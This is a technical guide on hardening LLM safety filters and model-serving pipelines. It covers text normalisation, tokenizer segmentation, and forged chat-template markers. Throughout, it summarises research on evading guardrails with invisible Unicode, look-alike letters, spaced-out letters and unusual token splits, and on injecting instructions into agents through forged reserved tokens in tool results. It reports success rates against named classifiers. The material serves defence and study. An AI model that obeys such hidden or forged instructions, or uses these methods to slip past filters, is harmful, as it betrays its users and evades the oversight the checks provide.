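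Normalization can also make a text longer. In the worst case, a single Arabic character that stands for a whole phrase becomes 18 characters, so any length limit that protects the filter's capacity has to be applied after normalization. Pieces cut from a normalized text stay normalized, but joining two normalized pieces can produce text that needs normalizing again, because one piece may end in a letter and the next begin with its accent.

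Invisible characters have ordinary uses, so a filter that removes all of them would damage legitimate text. Thai, Khmer and Burmese put no visible spaces between words, and a zero-width space can mark where a line may break, as *Institutional Books* (2026) explains in its account of cleaning scanned books. Several Indian scripts need invisible joiners to give letters the right shape. The emoji for a woman astronaut is a woman, a joiner and a rocket, so removing the joiner leaves a woman next to a rocket. For this reason, Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, advises against removing every zero-width character and recommends looking for the patterns that hidden messages use.

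The tag characters, invisible counterparts to the ASCII characters, have very few ordinary uses. Removing them would break the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales, which most services could accept. Joiners need more care. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2023) allows them in names only in limited contexts, and an operator could use similar rules for messages. The program should flag a long run of invisible characters even if it then removes them, because someone may have put them there on purpose and the cleaned text will no longer show that.

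Handling **look-alike letters** requires a table that pairs each one with the letter it resembles. Unicode publishes one with about 6,565 entries, but paultendo points out in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* that it is meant for detecting confusable names, not for rewriting text. The disagreement between the table and NFKC normalization is a reason to run the two steps in a set order. For example, NFKC turns "ſun", spelled with the long s of old printing, into "sun", but the table turns it into "fun" because ſ looks like an f. Whichever step runs first decides the word, and normalizing first gives the right one here.

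Replacing look-alikes with Latin letters everywhere would corrupt text in other scripts. The Russian word for a choir, "хор", consists entirely of letters that look like Latin ones and would become "xop". An operator can limit the damage by replacing letters only in words that mix scripts, though this misses a word spelled entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes.

Look-alike characters are a bigger problem in some languages than in others. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026) measured how much hidden information someone could store in a text by swapping characters for look-alikes. English text could hold 4.78 bits per character, equivalent to choosing among about 27 forms of each character, while text in some languages could hold less than one bit. Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters have almost no look-alikes, so much or all of the capacity in those languages came from Latin letters, digits and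 punctuation. A short table of look-alikes may therefore be enough for Korean text but miss many in English.

Some pipelines also strip accents, which removes marks that an attacker has piled onto letters. But it turns the German word "schön" (beautiful) into "schon" (already).

**Spacing** is cleaned up last because earlier steps can create new spaces. Reducing several spaces to one is harmless in a chat message, but it breaks Python programs, which depend on the spaces at the start of each line, and ruins tables drawn with characters. Joining single letters to turn "h e l l o" into "hello" is riskier because it would also turn "vitamins A B C" into "vitamins ABC". If every letter has a space after it, the word boundaries are lost, and "n o w h e r e" could be "nowhere" or "now here".

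### How much cleaning restores

Altered characters cause the same trouble for detectors of AI-written text as for safety filters, and *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) measured how well cleaning undid the changes. The method removed zero-width characters, replaced 47 kinds of look-alike characters and then applied NFKC. Before cleaning, texts with inserted zero-width characters shared no run of three characters with the originals. Cleaning raised their similarity to the originals to 0.999 out of 1, and 97% of the documents matched byte for byte. The other 3% differed only because NFKC also changed characters in the originals.

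Restoring the text also restored the detectors' performance. One detector, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model, wrongly labelled 98.5% of human-written texts containing zero-width characters as AI-written before cleaning, and 1.0% after. For texts with look-alike letters, cleaning returned detection to between 86% and 104% of its usual level. These results depend on the table's 47 pairs covering the look-alikes in the test texts, but an attacker can pick from thousands of others.

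The stage at which text is cleaned also matters. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another detector of AI-written text, at first cleaned both its training data and the texts it classified. Cleaning the training data removed altered examples that the model could have learned from. The later version trains on raw text and cleans only the texts it classifies, which proved an effective defence. For a safety filter, this suggests keeping altered examples in the training set even if the live service cleans everything, because some alterations will get through.

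### Six guardrails and altered prompts

Cleaning can reverse changes to characters but not to words, because a synonym is spelled with ordinary letters. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of change in *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*. They ran altered versions of 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks (texts meant to get a model to break its safety rules) through six guardrails, as vendors often call such filters. Twelve techniques changed characters, for example by hiding text in emoji, replacing letters with digits or reversing the direction of the text. Eight more changed words or introduced small misspellings.

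The character changes worked better overall, and some guardrails missed nearly everything produced by certain techniques. Hiding text in emoji and hiding it in tag characters were among the most effective techniques, but both leave characters that a cleaning program can find.

The changes to words and spelling gave very different results across guardrails. The last column of the table gives the average success of these techniques on prompt injections.

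| Guardrail | Unaltered injections caught | Success of word and spelling changes |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v1 | 38.31% | 95.18% |
| Protect AI v2 | 84.15% | 67.87% |
| Azure Prompt Shield (Microsoft) | 58.92% | 62.91% |
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 99.08% | 14.76% |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 99.85% | 2.76% |

The sixth, NeMo Guard, detects only jailbreaks, and caught 87.17% of them unaltered.

The success figures include texts that a guardrail missed before the change, so they are not strictly evasion rates, which would count only texts it had caught. Azure Prompt Shield caught 70 of the 78 unaltered jailbreaks, but its published percentages are fractions of all 78. The best word-changing technique got 12 jailbreaks past it. If those include the eight it had already missed, the technique added only four. Similarly, part of Protect AI v1's 95.18% may consist of injections that needed no alteration.

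Azure Prompt Shield does not reveal its scores, so Hackett and colleagues used the scores of a publicly available filter to decide which words to change. Seven of the eight techniques then succeeded more often against Azure on prompt injections, and the best had a success rate of 73.11%.

Hackett and colleagues did some checks of whether the altered prompts still worked on a target, but they call for more rigorous measurement. Their percentages measure only how often the guardrails failed. The number of missed prompts that a model would have understood and obeyed is likely lower, especially where a technique garbles most of the letters.

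### Whether models act on invisible text

Invisible characters placed between the letters of a visible word can break up the filter's tokens. They can also spell out a message of their own, which a person reading the screen would never notice. The hidden message is a serious problem only if the target decodes and follows it.

Graves tested this with trivia questions that contained an invisible instruction to give a different answer. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic produced 8,308 answers. Graves tested them with and without a tool for running code, and at four levels of help, from no hint to full decoding rules in the prompt. The table shows how often each model followed the hidden instruction, averaged over all levels of help.

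| Model | Without a code tool | With a code tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |

Most of this depends on the hints. With neither a hint nor a tool, no model followed the hidden instruction more than 1.1% of the time. With a tool but no hint, the rates were between 0% and 11%. With both, the most susceptible combinations reached 98% to 100%. An attacker who controls only a web page or an email can't normally add decoding rules to the system prompt, so the figures without hints fit that attacker best. An attacker who also writes the description of a tool the model uses may be able to supply the hint.

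The models also differed in which characters they could read. With a tool and hints, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the instructions in zero-width characters and almost none in tag characters. Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in tag characters but only 48% to 68% of those in zero-width characters. A filter has to cover both kinds, particularly if the operator may later change the target model. Newer models have replaced all five, and their rates may differ.

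In a much smaller test, the security company FireTail (2026) hid text in emoji and tried it on six chatbots, with similarly mixed results. It worked on Gemini, and on Grok at the second attempt, but not on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek or Meta's chatbot. With so few attempts, a failure does not show that a chatbot is safe.

An operator also can't expect the target model to report hidden instructions. Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran about 40,000 trials in which models graded documents containing such instructions, though not specifically in invisible characters. The instructions had a negligible effect on most leading models, but Gemini 3 Pro was vulnerable to long ones in some positions, and GPT-4o mini raised its scores by nearly 20 percentage points on average. Even the models that resisted almost never mentioned the attempt, whereas code that counts invisible characters would at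 least leave a record.

### Prompt Guard and the spaces between words

Meta's Prompt Guard shows how a fix to the cleaning step can create a new blind spot. Meta released the first version, an 86-million-parameter classifier, with the Llama 3.1 models in July 2024. Within days, Robust Intelligence (2024), a security company that is now part of Cisco, published a way to bypass it.

The researchers compared Prompt Guard's embeddings with those of the general-purpose model Meta had built it from. Training had noticeably changed the embeddings of words associated with known attacks but had hardly changed those of single letters. The researchers then added a space after every letter of 450 harmful prompts and removed the punctuation. Cisco reports that Prompt Guard had caught all 450 prompts in their normal form but missed 449 of the altered ones, an evasion rate of 99.8%.

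The likely reason is that the training examples contained few attacks written in separate letters, so the model never learned to connect those tokens with danger. The comparison of embeddings fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers did not retrain the model on such examples. Cisco says language models do understand the spaced-out prompts but gives no success rate. The OECD's *Meta's AI Safety Model Vulnerability Exposed* (2024) records the flaw as a hazard and reports no actual harm.

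Meta acknowledged the problem, and in 2025 it released version 2 in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, a changed tokenizer resists inserted spaces and broken-up tokens. Chester (2025), in *Tokenization Confusion*, examined the larger model's configuration file and found that the normalizer reduces runs of spaces to one, removes the remaining spaces, applies NFKC and then removes spaces again. The second removal makes sense because NFKC can turn special spaces into ordinary ones.

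Spacing out the letters no longer has any effect on such a filter, since "h e l l o" and "hello" become identical. But so do many texts that ought to stay different:

- "no where" → "nowhere"
- "now here" → "nowhere"

When cleaning removes spaces, "the parcel is now here" and "the parcel is nowhere" both reach the tokenizer as "theparcelisnowhere", although they mean opposite things. They get the same tokens and the same score. Further training can't teach the classifier to tell them apart, because cleaning has already removed the difference.

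After the filter removes the spaces, its Unigram tokenizer usually recovers the split that the writer intended. But it can join the end of one word to the start of the next, so "car pet" becomes "carpet". If the classifier relies on the token "pet", that token is now missing from its input.

Chester found that adding well-chosen words could do this to the terms Prompt Guard 2 relies on most. The classifier gave one altered prompt an 82% chance of being safe and another a 99% chance. Qwen 2.5, whose BPE tokenizer keeps the spaces, received the first prompt as ordinary words and reasoned that it should follow the instruction. Hyphens inside words also worked, because the normalizer removes spaces but not punctuation.

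Chester selected these few prompts, so they show that the weakness exists but not how common it is. He also says he can't guarantee that a target will understand and accept such a prompt. He thinks operators are more likely to put Prompt Guard in front of small models than large ones, and that a small model may not understand heavily altered text.

None of the steps that Chester lists removes zero-width characters. That fits a Cyber Security News report that engineers at the retailer Trendyol got instructions written in invisible characters past LlamaFirewall, a Meta tool that includes Prompt Guard. The report gives no success rates, but an operator who uses Prompt Guard 2 should still remove or flag these characters before the text is tokenized.

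Version 2 is still much better than version 1. In Meta's own test, with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless texts, the first version caught 21.2% of English jailbreaks and the second caught 97.5%, or 88.7% for the small model. Meta credits the gain to a new training objective, so these results don't measure the new tokenizer's contribution. Given the 21.2%, version 1 may have scored perfectly on Cisco's unaltered prompts because it flags text too readily. Cisco's evaluation used only harmful prompts, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

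Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* tells developers to move to the new version. Many may not have, as the Hugging Face page for the older *Prompt Guard 86M* showed about 4.49 million downloads in September 2026. Downloads are a poor guide to how many services rely on a model, but operators who installed Prompt Guard early should check which version they run.

### Splitting long texts into windows

Both Prompt Guard 2 models have a context window of 512 tokens, the most they can accept at a time. If a program cuts longer text off at that limit, the filter never receives the rest, so an attacker can evade the filter by putting the harmful part after the cutoff. Meta recommends splitting long texts into segments and scanning them in parallel.

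Splitting introduces a smaller gap, because a sentence can begin in one window and end in the next, with neither half looking suspicious. Overlapping windows close most of it. With an overlap of 64 tokens, each new window starts 448 tokens after the previous one, so the number of windows for a text of *n* tokens, where *n* is more than 512, is

1 + (*n* − 512) / 448, with the fraction rounded up.

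For 2,000 tokens the fraction is 1,488 / 448, or 3.3, which rounds up to 4 and gives five windows:

| Window | Tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1–512 |
| 2 | 449–960 |
| 3 | 897–1,408 |
| 4 | 1,345–1,856 |
| 5 | 1,793–2,000 |

Four windows would be enough without an overlap. Adding a fifth allows for an overlap, which guarantees that any passage of up to 64 tokens lies whole in at least one window. If the tokenizer adds a marker at each end, a window has room for only 510 tokens of text, but five windows are still enough. A passage longer than 64 tokens may still be split between two windows, and no overlap helps if an instruction depends on something a thousand tokens earlier.

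Meta measured how long each model takes to process a full window on an A100, a data-centre chip: 92.4 milliseconds for the larger model and 19.3 for the smaller one. Five windows in a row would take the larger model nearly half a second. Running them in parallel avoids most of the delay but not the extra computation. The operator usually acts on the highest of the five scores, so a harmless text has five chances to cause a false alarm.

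Fragmented text fills a window sooner. The word "course" is normally one token, but it takes six when its letters are separated. At five letters a word, a 512-token window holds only about a hundred such words, and the 64-token overlap holds about a dozen. An instruction that would normally fit inside the overlap can then be split between two windows. The program should therefore clean the text before splitting it, and count tokens with the filter's own tokenizer rather than estimate them from the number of words.

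### What to do with the cleaned text

If a filter removes invisible characters before judging a text, but the service then sends the original to the target, the target can receive an instruction that the filter never judged. The service should send the target the same text that the filter judged.

| Policy | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on the cleaned text | The filter scores the cleaned text, and the target receives the same copy. | Cleaning errors reach the target, such as 102 for 10². |
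| Reject | The service refuses any text that cleaning would change in a suspicious way. | Harmless users get refusals, often because they pasted text from elsewhere. |
| Score both | The filter scores the original and the cleaned text, and the service blocks the message if either score is too high. | Each message costs twice as much to check, and false alarms can come from either version. |

Passing on the cleaned text suits ordinary chat, where few people would mind losing a circled digit. Rejecting the text makes sense for narrow fields such as usernames and order numbers, which don't need invisible characters or mixed scripts. For general messages, rejection would block many people who write in Hindi or Thai, unless the rule makes exceptions for their scripts.

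Scoring both the original and the cleaned text is the better choice for program code, mathematics and multilingual text, where heavy cleaning does the most harm. If both scores are low, the target can receive the original. But if the original contains characters that the filter can't interpret, a low score is weak evidence that the text is harmless. The operator should remove those characters before sending either version, or hold the message back.

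*Institutional Books* similarly divides scanned text into two versions. It applies NFC and removes zero-width spaces to make a "soft" version, which readers receive. It also makes a temporary "hard" version for comparing passages, with NFKC, plain quotation marks and all line breaks flattened. A filter could likewise score both versions and send only the soft one to the target, with exceptions for scripts that need their invisible characters.

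An agent that can open the original attachment or fetch the web page again with a tool gets the uncleaned text. It may also have the code tool that made hidden instructions much more effective in Graves's tests. The same cleaning and scoring therefore have to run on whatever the tools return, as well as on the user's message.

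## Controlling token numbers and reserved tokens at the input

Cleaning determines which characters reach the tokenizer, but users can still control some of the token numbers that reach the target. A user who is allowed to send token numbers directly can choose an unusual segmentation. Even when a service accepts only text, a user can sometimes type a string that the tokenizer converts into a reserved token, so that part of the message reaches the target as the start of a new turn. The operator can prevent both in code because the tokenizer runs on the operator's machines.

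### Counting segmentations

A string of *n* characters has *n* − 1 places where a tokenizer could cut it. If every substring were in the vocabulary, the tokenizer could cut or not cut at each place independently, so the string would have 2^(*n*−1) segmentations. A seven-letter word such as "penguin" would have 2^6, or 64.

Real vocabularies lack many substrings, so the true number of segmentations is lower. The nine-token vocabulary from the string-search example allows only four of the eight conceivable segmentations of "hugs", because it has no entry for "hu", "gs" or "ugs". The four are hugs, hug + s, h + ug + s and h + u + g + s. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3's vocabulary allows 90 of the 2,048 conceivable segmentations of one 12-character string.

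The three models that Zheng and colleagues tested performed worse when text was split into single characters than when it was split at random. With single characters, Qwen 2.5 kept 90.8% of its usual performance, Llama 3.1 kept 79.4% and OLMo 2 kept 62.0%. The loss also depended on the task. Qwen 2.5's score did not fall on DROP, a reading test, but it fell from 72.4 to 45.8 on Winograd, which asks what a pronoun refers to.

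All three models kept more of their performance when they wrote a short answer than when they had to pick an option immediately. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model's own output, which is normally in canonical tokens, gives it familiar text to continue from. A classifier that returns a single label has no such text to continue from. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) covers 27 languages and reports that robustness also varies strongly between them.

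### Why safety training can miss unusual segmentations

Geh and colleagues found that unusual segmentations can weaken safety classifiers as well as a model's own safety training. They explain this by the difference in scale between pretraining and safety training. Pretraining uses so much text that a model learns the meaning of a word in many segmentations, including ones that never appeared in training. Safety training comes later and uses comparatively little data, so its effect may not extend far beyond the canonical segmentations in that data.

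Zheng and colleagues' results complicate this account. They split text into single characters and gave it to models from different stages of training. Models that had only been pretrained showed some grasp of the question but replied with misspelt nonsense. After instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests paired with good answers, the replies were fluent. Instruction tuning is also a small adjustment made with canonical text, yet its effect carried over to unusual segmentations.

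The amount of data therefore can't be the whole explanation. Zheng and colleagues think the pretrained models treated the text as misspelt and reproduced the mistakes, while the tuned models had learned to answer a request without copying its style. Perhaps fluent writing carries over more easily than refusing particular requests, but neither study tested that.

### Accepting only text

The simplest defence is to accept only text, as most public services do. A segmentation found on a private copy of the model is then useless against the service. Geh and colleagues point out that some customers need to send token numbers, for example for fine-tuning, and would lose that ability.

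For those customers, the service can re-encode the input. It turns the numbers into text, gives the text to the filter, tokenizes it again and sends the new numbers to the target. With the nine-token vocabulary, if a user sends 3, 6 (h + ug), the service decodes them to "hug" and sends 7 to the target, which discards the user's segmentation.

Geh and colleagues say that re-encoding solves the problem completely if every token stands for a different string, but that in most vocabularies some tokens share a string. In Gemma 2, for example, tokens 330 and 235317 both stand for the letter q. Geh and colleagues counted 8,381 such pairs in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3.

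The larger pair counts are high for vocabularies of this size, possibly because one large group of tokens produces many pairs. If 788 tokens all decoded to the same string, they would make 788 × 787 / 2, or 310,078 pairs. Such a group probably consists of tokens that hold only part of a character, because many programs display them all as the same replacement symbol.

When more than one token number decodes to q, the tokenizer produces the same number for q whichever one the user sent, so duplicates do not restore an attacker's choice of numbers. But re-encoding can change a harmless input, so an operator who rejects every input that changes will reject some from innocent customers.

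If a program decodes tokens one at a time, a character such as é that is split across two tokens becomes two replacement symbols. The program should join the bytes of the whole input before decoding them, and reject the input if they don't form valid text.

Ordinary text can also change on its way through a tokenizer. *The Foundations of Tokenization* (2024) notes that preprocessing and "unknown" tokens can give different strings the same encoding. An operator can find such losses by tokenizing a text, decoding it and comparing the result with the original. *TokEval* (2026), a suite of tokenizer tests, scores this comparison by whether the texts match exactly and by the character error rate, which is the number of character edits between them divided by the length of the original.

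If a normalizer strips the only accent from a 200-character message, the exact match fails but the error rate is only 0.005. Many failed matches with tiny error rates suggest a systematic change like this, while a high error rate suggests a serious fault.

Re-encoding works for text from outside the target model, but for text the model wrote itself, it can produce different tokens from the ones the model generated. In an example from LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), a model writes "Hello" as two tokens, Hel + lo, and re-encoding turns them into one. Developers who train an agent on its own output need the original token numbers, and vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* links the mismatch to unstable training.

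The server should therefore store the token numbers the model generated and re-encode only what users, documents and tools supply. An earlier answer that a user's program sends back counts as outside text, since the program could have changed it.

These input controls don't help once people can run their own copy of the model. The developer then has to change the model itself, for example by training it on varied segmentations, as *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) proposes. Geh and colleagues suspect that a full solution would have to build safety into pretraining.

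### When a message turns into structure

A chat model receives a whole conversation as one list of numbers. A chat template arranges the messages and separates them with reserved tokens that mark where each turn starts, who is speaking and which parts came from a tool. Developers of open-weight models publish the template and the character strings that stand for these tokens.

Many serving programs fill in the template first and then tokenize the whole string. The tokenizer matches reserved strings before it splits the rest, and it can't distinguish a reserved string from the template from one typed by a user. If a web page contains the characters that open a system turn (which an operator uses to give a model its standing instructions), the target receives the same token number as it would for a real system turn.

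In Qwen3, the 12-character marker that opens a turn can reach the model as one reserved token or as six ordinary tokens. Both decode to the same text, and the request and text log are identical in either case. A filter with a different tokenizer usually receives some punctuation and a word or two, while the target model receives the end of one speaker's turn and the start of another's.

Careless re-encoding can even create this problem. If a user sends the six ordinary tokens, decoding produces the marker's text, and the standard tokenizer then turns that text into the reserved token.

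### What the reserved token adds

A forged marker might influence a model through its token number or because its text looks like a boundary. Zhan and colleagues separated these two effects using InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an agent reads a tool result that contains a planted instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent then calls the tool the attacker named. The researchers kept the text of the forged markers identical but encoded them as either reserved tokens or ordinary ones. A marker split into ordinary tokens takes up more of them, so in the reserved version they split some ordinary words until both prompts had the same number of tokens.

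The table gives the attack's success when the planted instruction called for a harmful action. In the last column, plain role labels such as "System:" replaced the markers.

| Model | Markers as reserved tokens | Same markers as ordinary tokens | Plain labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% |

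On three of the four models, the attack lost most of its success when the forged turn used ordinary tokens instead of reserved ones. Qwen3 8B could still recognize the forged turn from its text, apparently by reasoning about it. When Zhan and colleagues turned off its reasoning, the attack's success rate with ordinary tokens fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while the rate with reserved tokens rose slightly.

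Zhan and colleagues also explain why Deng and colleagues had earlier found no effect of splitting markers on Qwen3 8B. Deng and colleagues measured the probability of the attacker's tool call at a point where it was already almost 100%, so a difference could hardly show.

Instruction tuning is probably the cause. Reserved tokens appear in it only where the speaker actually changes, so a model can learn to treat them as reliable signs of a new speaker. In three pairs of models, the instruction-tuned version responded more strongly to the reserved token than the pretrained version did.

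The effect was smaller in AgentDojo, a benchmark of complete, multi-step tasks. Encoding the markers as ordinary tokens lowered attack success by 10.3 percentage points on Qwen3 8B and 6.8 on Qwen3 32B. An attack in AgentDojo succeeds only if the agent finishes the attacker's whole task, which it often fails to do anyway.

### The flag that misses tool markers

In Hugging Face's library, the setting `split_special_tokens` makes a tokenizer split the text of a special token like any other text. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* lists it as off by default. The setting affects only the tokens that a model's configuration declares special. Developers often add tool markers without declaring them special, and the tokenizer still turns each of these into a single reserved token without warning.

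Two studies from September 2026 counted how often this happens. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) tested 256 of the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub, keeping those that had a chat template and reserved tokens and that loaded without extra code. They put each model's own marker strings into a user message. All 256 tokenizers turned at least one string into a reserved token, and 56.6% still did so with the flag on. The markers that got through were mostly those around tool calls, tool results and the model's reasoning.

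The result depended heavily on the developer. With the flag on, none of the tokenizers from Meta, Google and OpenAI were vulnerable to this, though the sample included only 16 of them. The vulnerable share was 84.7% among the 59 Qwen models and 72.2% among the 18 DeepSeek models.

Zhan and colleagues used a larger sample of 400 chat models, which shared 67 tokenizer configurations. The flag missed tool or reasoning markers in 33 of the configurations, covering 255 of the models. They then forged tool results using only the markers that the flag misses. Across four models, the reserved tokens raised attack success by 9.4 to 19.9 points compared with the same text in ordinary tokens. So the flag leaves a gap in tool results, which bring an agent most of its untrusted text.

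### Refusing or deleting marker text

Some software rejects text that contains special tokens. OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, raises an error by default when a text contains one, according to a copy of its source code hosted by GeneNetwork. The reason given in the code's comments is that such tokens could be used to trick a model into unwanted behaviour.

Refusing input that contains marker text is safe, but it also blocks people who write about language models. In *Disallowed special token found*, a post on a coding assistant's support forum, a programmer posting as krzysztop asked how to use files from a course on language models. The files were blocked because they contained marker text, and someone replied that the block was deliberate.

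Deleting the markers lets the message through but damages it. The program also has to repeat the search, because a deletion can join the characters on either side into a new match. For example, deleting "ab" from "aabb" leaves "ab".

### Encoding messages separately from the template

Yang and colleagues propose a method that keeps the message intact and still prevents it from producing reserved tokens. They call it nameless tokenization, because no text in a message can name a reserved token. It works in three steps:

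1. Make a copy of the tokenizer and empty its table of reserved strings. The copy still cuts ordinary text exactly as before.
2. Fill in the chat template with placeholders where the messages will go. Every reserved string in the result must then come from the template, so the program can write those reserved numbers directly.
3. Put the messages in place of the placeholders and encode all the remaining text with the copy.

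The method guarantees that the copy never produces a reserved number, whatever the text, so the operator doesn't have to predict how an attacker might write a marker. Yang and colleagues confirmed this with 16,415 variations on marker strings. The standard tokenizers produced a reserved token for 27.3% of them, the flag reduced that to 5.1%, and the new method reduced it to zero.

The encoder had almost no effect on normal input. All attack-free prompts got the same tokens as before, and average accuracy on three ordinary tasks was 88.9%, against 89.1% with standard tokenization. Zhan and colleagues built a similar encoder, which changed no tokens in 545 harmless tool outputs.

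They also warn against calling the BPE part of the tokenizer directly as a shortcut. This skips the table of reserved strings, but it also skips the normalizer and other preparation. The shortcut dropped leading spaces, lost some accents and returned nothing for emoji, but it worked correctly on the plain marker strings that a developer would probably test.

For some models, emptying the table isn't enough either. Kimi K2 has five tool markers in its main vocabulary, so ordinary merges could still produce them. For such models, Zhan and colleagues use an encoder that finds the shortest segmentation without the forbidden tokens. Such a segmentation always exists because the vocabulary contains a token for each byte.

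According to Mistral AI's *Demystifying Mistral's Instruct Tokenization & Chat Templates*, the company's library tokenizes each message separately and converts the request directly to token numbers, without building a single long string first. Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* lists resistance to prompt injection as one reason for using reserved tokens, but that resistance depends on the software that serves the model. When Yang and colleagues ran Mistral's Ministral 3 8B with standard tokenization, forged user turns succeeded every time.

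### Where the lossless encoding falls short

Nameless tokenization removes the reserved token but leaves the marker's text in the message. Yang and colleagues tested it on five models against three methods that alter that text. The first column of figures shows how well the models answered questions about marker text, such as how many markers a log contains, so higher is better. The other columns show how often a planted instruction succeeded when forged markers introduced it.

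| Defence | Questions about markers | Forged user turn | Forged system message | Forged tool result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 99.9% | 46.9% | 33.1% |
| Delete markers | 2.2% | 74.6% | 64.5% | 34.0% |
| Replace with a placeholder | 23.0% | 77.8% | 61.8% | 64.4% |
| Replace with look-alike characters | 24.1% | 94.7% | 59.7% | 23.8% |
| Nameless tokenization | 59.9% | 92.8% | 68.0% | 7.4% |

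On forged system messages, average compliance rose from 46.9% to 68.0%, though the change varied widely between models. Compliance rose from 25.7% to 90.9% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 8.8% to 51.7% on Gemma 4 31B, but fell from 100% to 71.3% on Qwen 3.8 27B.

The likely reason is that, without working markers, the planted instruction sits inside the user message that the model is about to answer, whereas working markers put it in a separate system message followed by an empty user turn. All three ways of altering the text also raised the average, so the problem isn't specific to nameless tokenization.

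Forged user turns remained almost as effective, because text that only looks like a boundary still strongly influences the model. An instruction with misspelt markers, which never produced a reserved token, succeeded 93.0% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the same instruction with no marker. Deleting the markers worked better against forged turns, but it made questions about the markers almost unanswerable.

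These results seem to conflict with the large effects that Zhan and colleagues measured, but in Yang and colleagues' tests a reserved token could raise compliance only a little. The models had only a short task description, with no warning about instructions in the user's message, so most of them often obeyed even a plain planted instruction.

Nameless tokenization mattered much more when the system message also included a sentence telling the model to treat the user's message as data. With that sentence, plain planted instructions succeeded only 4.1% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, but forged user turns still succeeded 98.3% of the time. Nameless tokenization cut the success rate of forged user turns to 50.0%. On Qwen 3.8 27B, it cut the success rate of forged tool results from 53.4% to 0.7%. GPT-OSS 20B obeyed nearly every planted instruction, with or without the added sentence or nameless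 tokenization. The results with the added sentence don't cover forged system messages, so they don't show whether it would prevent the rise to 68.0%.

An attacker can also adapt to separate encoding. Zhan and colleagues blocked the reserved tokens and let a simulated attacker search for other spellings of the markers. On three of the four models, the attack worked best when it replaced each marker with an ordinary token whose embedding was close to the reserved token's. Attack success returned to 92.2% on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 98.0% without any defence, and to 70.4% on GLM-4.5, compared with 72.0%. Separate encoding therefore stops the standard attack and makes a determined attacker do more work, but it isn't enough on its own.

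Combining this defence with others needs testing too. Yang and colleagues tried it on a model with segment embeddings, which label each token as instruction or data. Forged user turns fell from 26.0% to 2.0%, but forged system messages rose from 20.6% to 63.2%. Another model, trained with a stronger separation of instructions and data, resisted nearly all the attacks without a change to its tokenization, but its accuracy on harmless tasks was 11.4 points lower than the ordinary version's.

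### Input checklist

1. **Accept text only.** If some customers must send token numbers, refuse reserved numbers and invalid bytes, then decode and re-encode the rest. An operator who knows of glitch tokens can replace them at the same point.
2. **Clean before looking for markers.** NFKC can turn full-width characters into ordinary ones and so complete a marker that wasn't there before.
3. **Label where each piece of text came from.** User messages, retrieved documents and tool results are all untrusted, and so are earlier answers that a user's program sends back.
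4. **Encode untrusted text separately.** Use a tokenizer copy without the table of reserved strings, and check whether the model keeps any reserved tokens in its main vocabulary. The `split_special_tokens` flag is enough only if tests show that it covers every marker, including those for tools and reasoning.
5. **Decide what happens to marker text.** Mistral AI's library, for example, has a setting to ignore special tokens, keep them or raise an error. A narrow form field can refuse them, while a coding assistant should normally keep their text as ordinary tokens.
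6. **Compare the structure.** Fill in the template once with harmless placeholder text and once with the real messages. The list of reserved tokens must be the same both times. LMSYS uses a similar check, comparing the reserved tokens first and the decoded text between them separately, so that a harmless difference in segmentation doesn't raise an alarm.
7. **Run round-trip tests.** Include accents, emoji, leading spaces and every language the service supports, since plain English text can pass while the others fail.
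8. **Log the token numbers as well as the text.** A text log can't show whether a marker reached the target as structure. vLLM can return the exact numbers of both the prompt and the answer.
9. **Tell the target that untrusted text is data, and measure the effect.** Test forged user turns, system messages and tool results separately, because a defence can improve one and worsen another.
10. **Repeat the tests after every change** to the model, the tokenizer, the chat template or the serving program.

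## Choosing a tokenizer for a safety classifier

Text cleaning can't reliably remove an extra letter typed in front of a word, because the result contains only ordinary characters. That one letter can change how a tokenizer splits the word, and a classifier may then miss a word that any reader would recognize. The risk depends partly on the tokenization method, so it helps to check the tokenizer before choosing or training a filter.

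### How one letter hides a word

Suppose a spam filter has learned that the token "offer" often signals advertising. A sender writes "a special coffer", which readers still understand to mean an offer. The relevant entries in the filter's vocabulary are "c", "coff", "offer" and "er".

A tokenizer that takes the longest match from the left, as WordPiece does, splits "coffer" into "coff" and "er", because "coff" is longer than "c", the only other entry that matches the start of the word. The filter no longer receives the number for "offer", and the two numbers it does receive are unrelated to it.

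BPE can also lose the word in another way. If an early rule joins c and o, no later rule can use that o to build "offer".

Unigram compares complete splits. Suppose the probabilities are 0.01 for "c", 0.00001 for "coff", 0.002 for "offer" and 0.01 for "er". The first row of the table shows the result, and the second shows the result if "coff" is a much more common chunk.

| Probability of "coff" | c + offer | coff + er | Unigram picks |
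|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.01 × 0.002 = 0.00002 | 0.00001 × 0.01 = 0.0000001 | c + offer |
| 0.005 | 0.01 × 0.002 = 0.00002 | 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005 | coff + er |

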